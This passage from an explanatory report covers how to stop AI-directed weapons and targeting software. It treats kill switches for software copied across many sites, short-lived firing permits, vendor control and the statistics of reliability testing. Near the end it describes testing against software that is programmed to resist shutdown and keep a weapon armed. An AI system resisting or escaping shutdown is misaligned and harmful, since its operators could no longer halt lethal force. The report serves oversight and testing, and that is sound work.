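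The AI that chooses targets may run on a command network instead of on the weapon, where it can combine reports from many sensors and pass targets to whichever weapons are nearby. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that regulators should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right. The January memo includes a project to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

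Existing rules may not cover command software. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The Coons-Reed bill covers AI capabilities as well as weapons, but one of its exceptions is for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this exception excludes command software.

The kill switch named in the title of a House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), is also harder to apply to a network than to a drone, which has only one body. Command software may have copies in several data centres, at field headquarters and on vehicles, and an army may set them to replace one another automatically if a missile destroys some of them. The same feature would restart the software after its owner switched off one copy.

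Suppose there are 20 copies and an order to stop works on each of them 99% of the time, independently (these are invented figures). The chance that at least one keeps running is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

or 18%. With a single copy it would be 1%.

Switching everything off may also be dangerous, because other services may depend on the same software. If the software supplies weapons with the positions of friendly troops and a list of hospitals, a drone already in the air would lose both. The owner needs to stop the software from assigning targets while keeping those services running. The owner also needs to cancel the targets already sent, since a drone may keep following its last order after the network stops transmitting.

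One solution is to extend the expiring authority described earlier. Each weapon would accept a target only with a short-lived digital permit from a separate machine that the command software can't control. The owner could stop the attacks by no longer issuing permits, no matter how many copies of the software were still running. But an enemy who destroyed the permit machine would halt every weapon that relied on it.

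The owner then has to decide who controls the permits. An AI company that runs a model on its own computers could cut off access. To prevent this, the White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* adds that agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

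An army has a good reason for this rule, because without it a company could switch off the army's air defences during a battle. But the company may be the first to learn that its model is choosing the wrong targets, and it could then warn the government but not stop the model. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but does not specify who in the chain of command must be able to switch the system off. If three headquarters share the same software, each may assume that another will switch it off.

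### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose an owner claims that a stop works at least 99.9% of the time, the reliability that American test ranges require of a termination system. A tester orders the weapon to stop n times and sees no failures. If the true reliability were 99.9%, the chance of such a perfect run would be 0.999ⁿ. To support the claim with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

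0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2

The tester therefore needs 2,995 trials without a failure. Each extra nine in the claim multiplies the work by about ten:

| Claimed reliability | Trials without a failure, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

If the plan allows one failure, the number of trials required rises from 2,995 to about 4,740. The tester has to set the number of allowed failures beforehand, because a manufacturer who restarts the count after every failure may eventually get a perfect run by luck.

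A stop that only just meets the standard will usually fail this test. If its true reliability is 99.9%, it has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, a stop can fail no more than about once in 13,400 demands.

Repeated tests are also expensive if the stop destroys the weapon. Suppose the stop has two channels, either of which can stop the weapon alone. If they fail independently, each can fail up to 3.2% of the time and the pair will still work 99.9% of the time. Showing that for one channel takes only 94 trials without a failure, so testing both separately would take 188.

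These 188 trials do not show that the channels are independent. Suppose both rely on one battery, which is flat on 1 demand in 100. The pair would then fail at least ten times as often as claimed, yet there is a 15% chance that the battery would cause no failures in 188 trials. If the testers always charged the battery first, it would cause none. They also need to trigger both channels together, with the batteries and wiring in the condition troops would find them.

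### Choosing which damage to test

A damaged weapon may respond to a stop command differently from an undamaged one. If a weapon has 12 parts that each either work or fail, it has 2¹² = 4,096 possible states, including the undamaged one. Running 2,995 trials in each state would take more than 12 million trials. If each part could also be half-working, there would be 531,441 states.

Testers can start with the likeliest states. The table assumes that each part has an invented 5% chance of failing during a mission, independently of the others:

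| Broken parts | Number of states | Chance on a mission | Chance of more broken parts than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 54% | 46% |
| 1 | 12 | 34% | 12% |
| 2 | 66 | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 220 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 495 | 0.2% | 0.02% |

Testing every state with up to two broken parts would cover 79 states and 98% of missions. If the stop failed in all the other states, it would work in at most 98% of missions. To leave less than 0.1% of missions untested, testers would have to cover every state with up to four broken parts, or 794 states.

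Random sampling takes far fewer trials. Testers draw a damage state for each trial, with more likely states coming up more often. The formula above applies to the whole mix, so 2,995 trials without a failure would support an average reliability of 99.9%. This method works well if the probabilities are right and nobody is choosing the damage. A state that occurs once in 10,000 missions has about a 26% chance of appearing in the sample. If that state disables the stop, an enemy who discovers this can try to cause it on purpose.

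Testers should therefore add the states that would do most harm, which are those in which the stop has failed and the weapon can still find and attack a target. They should also look at where the parts are, because a fragment or a fire will often break neighbouring parts together. Testers can get a list of such groups from the Abrams modellers' first step, which works out which components each hit would damage.

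Software testers sometimes use a smaller set of trials that covers every pair of settings. For 12 parts, seven well-chosen states are enough for each pair to appear in all four combinations of working and broken. But on average about half the parts are broken in those states, so the drone could not fly in many of them. The method is better suited to combinations of weather, software version and operating mode.

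Good design can reduce the testing problem more than clever sampling can. If the stop depends on only three of the 12 parts and none of the other nine can interfere with it, those three have just eight possible states. A separate receiver, battery and release lock therefore make the stop much easier to test.

### Why a software update reopens the question

A successful trial is evidence about the version of the software tested. An update to the planner might delay a stop order, restart a timer, or put the weapon in a situation that nobody tested. The directive requires testing after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work, and tailored tests of each new operating state. A change in how the weapon moves from one state to another may require retesting the whole system.

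These requirements conflict with the speed Hegseth wants. In the January memo, the Department of War set a goal of deploying new AI models within 30 days of their public release. If stopping a weapon depended on such a model, testers would have to run about 100 trials a day to complete 2,995 in that time.

Under the Coons-Reed bill, each verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". The bill would also require tests after changes, but a contractor could argue that an updated weapon is similar enough not to need a new review. Even one changed line of code could make a substantial difference to stopping the weapon if that line controls the release lock.

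Since September, Pentagon rules have required a person to review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A reviewer may catch an obvious mistake in the code, but review does not replace testing the weapon itself.

The owner also has to notice changes in how and where troops use the weapon, since these can make old tests irrelevant, and the weapon may then need testing again. The directive requires monitoring to catch such changes, which an owner might otherwise miss. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten military AI projects and found that officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously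 monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

Designers can limit retesting by separating the shutdown mechanism from everything that changes often. If the mechanism runs on its own hardware with unchanged software, much of the evidence from earlier trials still applies. Testers can then concentrate on its connections to the rest of the weapon and repeat a fixed set of trials after every update.

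### What simulation leaves unproved

The directive calls for modelling and simulation in software tests "whenever feasible". A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, include damage that would destroy a real drone, and repeat the same failure until engineers understand it. Simulation is the only practical way to test most of the 4,096 damage states.

But a simulated trial shows only that the stop works under the simulator's assumptions. The JLENS airship's emergency device had no batteries, but the airship would have passed any simulation that assumed they were installed. A simulation that assumed the Oerlikon gun's drive was intact would not have predicted that the gun would swing along the firing line.

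Running more simulated trials doesn't reveal a fault that the simulator leaves out. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a fault that would make the stop fail half the time. Even if a million simulated stops all succeed, the expected failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%, five times the 0.1% limit for a 99.9% reliability claim.

Physical trials can reveal such gaps. Testers might use the simulator to find the conditions in which the stop comes closest to failing, then reproduce a sample of them with real weapons, radios and jammers. If the simulator predicts that a damaged drone will stop in two seconds and the real one takes nine, testers shouldn't count the simulated successes until they can explain the difference. The White House memorandum calls for an AI test range and standard test methods, which could help if they include physical trials.

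### The evidence to ask for

An evaluator should first ask how long a stop takes, from the moment a person decides to stop the weapon until it can no longer use force. Timing it from when the weapon receives the order would leave out slow operators, network delays and repeated transmissions. The slowest stops matter more than the average. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres if it stops in two seconds, but 1.2 kilometres if it takes 40. If the weapon's authority to use force expires unless renewed, the evaluator should count the full period between renewal and expiry, because the weapon may have received a renewal just before the decision.

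Results under jamming and damage should be reported separately. Suppose a manufacturer runs 2,900 trials on undamaged weapons with a clear radio link and has no failures, then runs 95 under jamming and has 20. The combined success rate is 99.3%, but under jamming it is only 79%. The evaluator also needs the records of any trials the manufacturer threw out, and the reasons. Partial compliance should count as a failure. Sahoo's correction ratio of 0.9 may be acceptable for a change of course, but a release lock that has moved nine-tenths of the way may still let the weapon fire.

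To check that the channels are independent, the evaluator needs wiring diagrams, parts lists and the origin of the software in each channel. Testers should then disable everything the channels might share, one item at a time, including the main battery, the flight computer and the source of position data. They should also run trials with the main software programmed to resist shutdown and keep the weapon armed, because a stop that depends on that software won't help if a fault or an intruder has changed the software's priorities.

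The last step is to check the weapon's final state without relying on its own report. Testers can read the position of the release lock through a separate circuit, inspect the fuze, and replace the warhead with a harmless substitute before trying to make the weapon fire. They should try again after shaking the weapon, restarting its computer and restoring the radio link, because a latch can slip and software can rearm the weapon. For a command network, testers can check every copy and every weapon that has received a target, then send a test target and confirm that no weapon accepts it.
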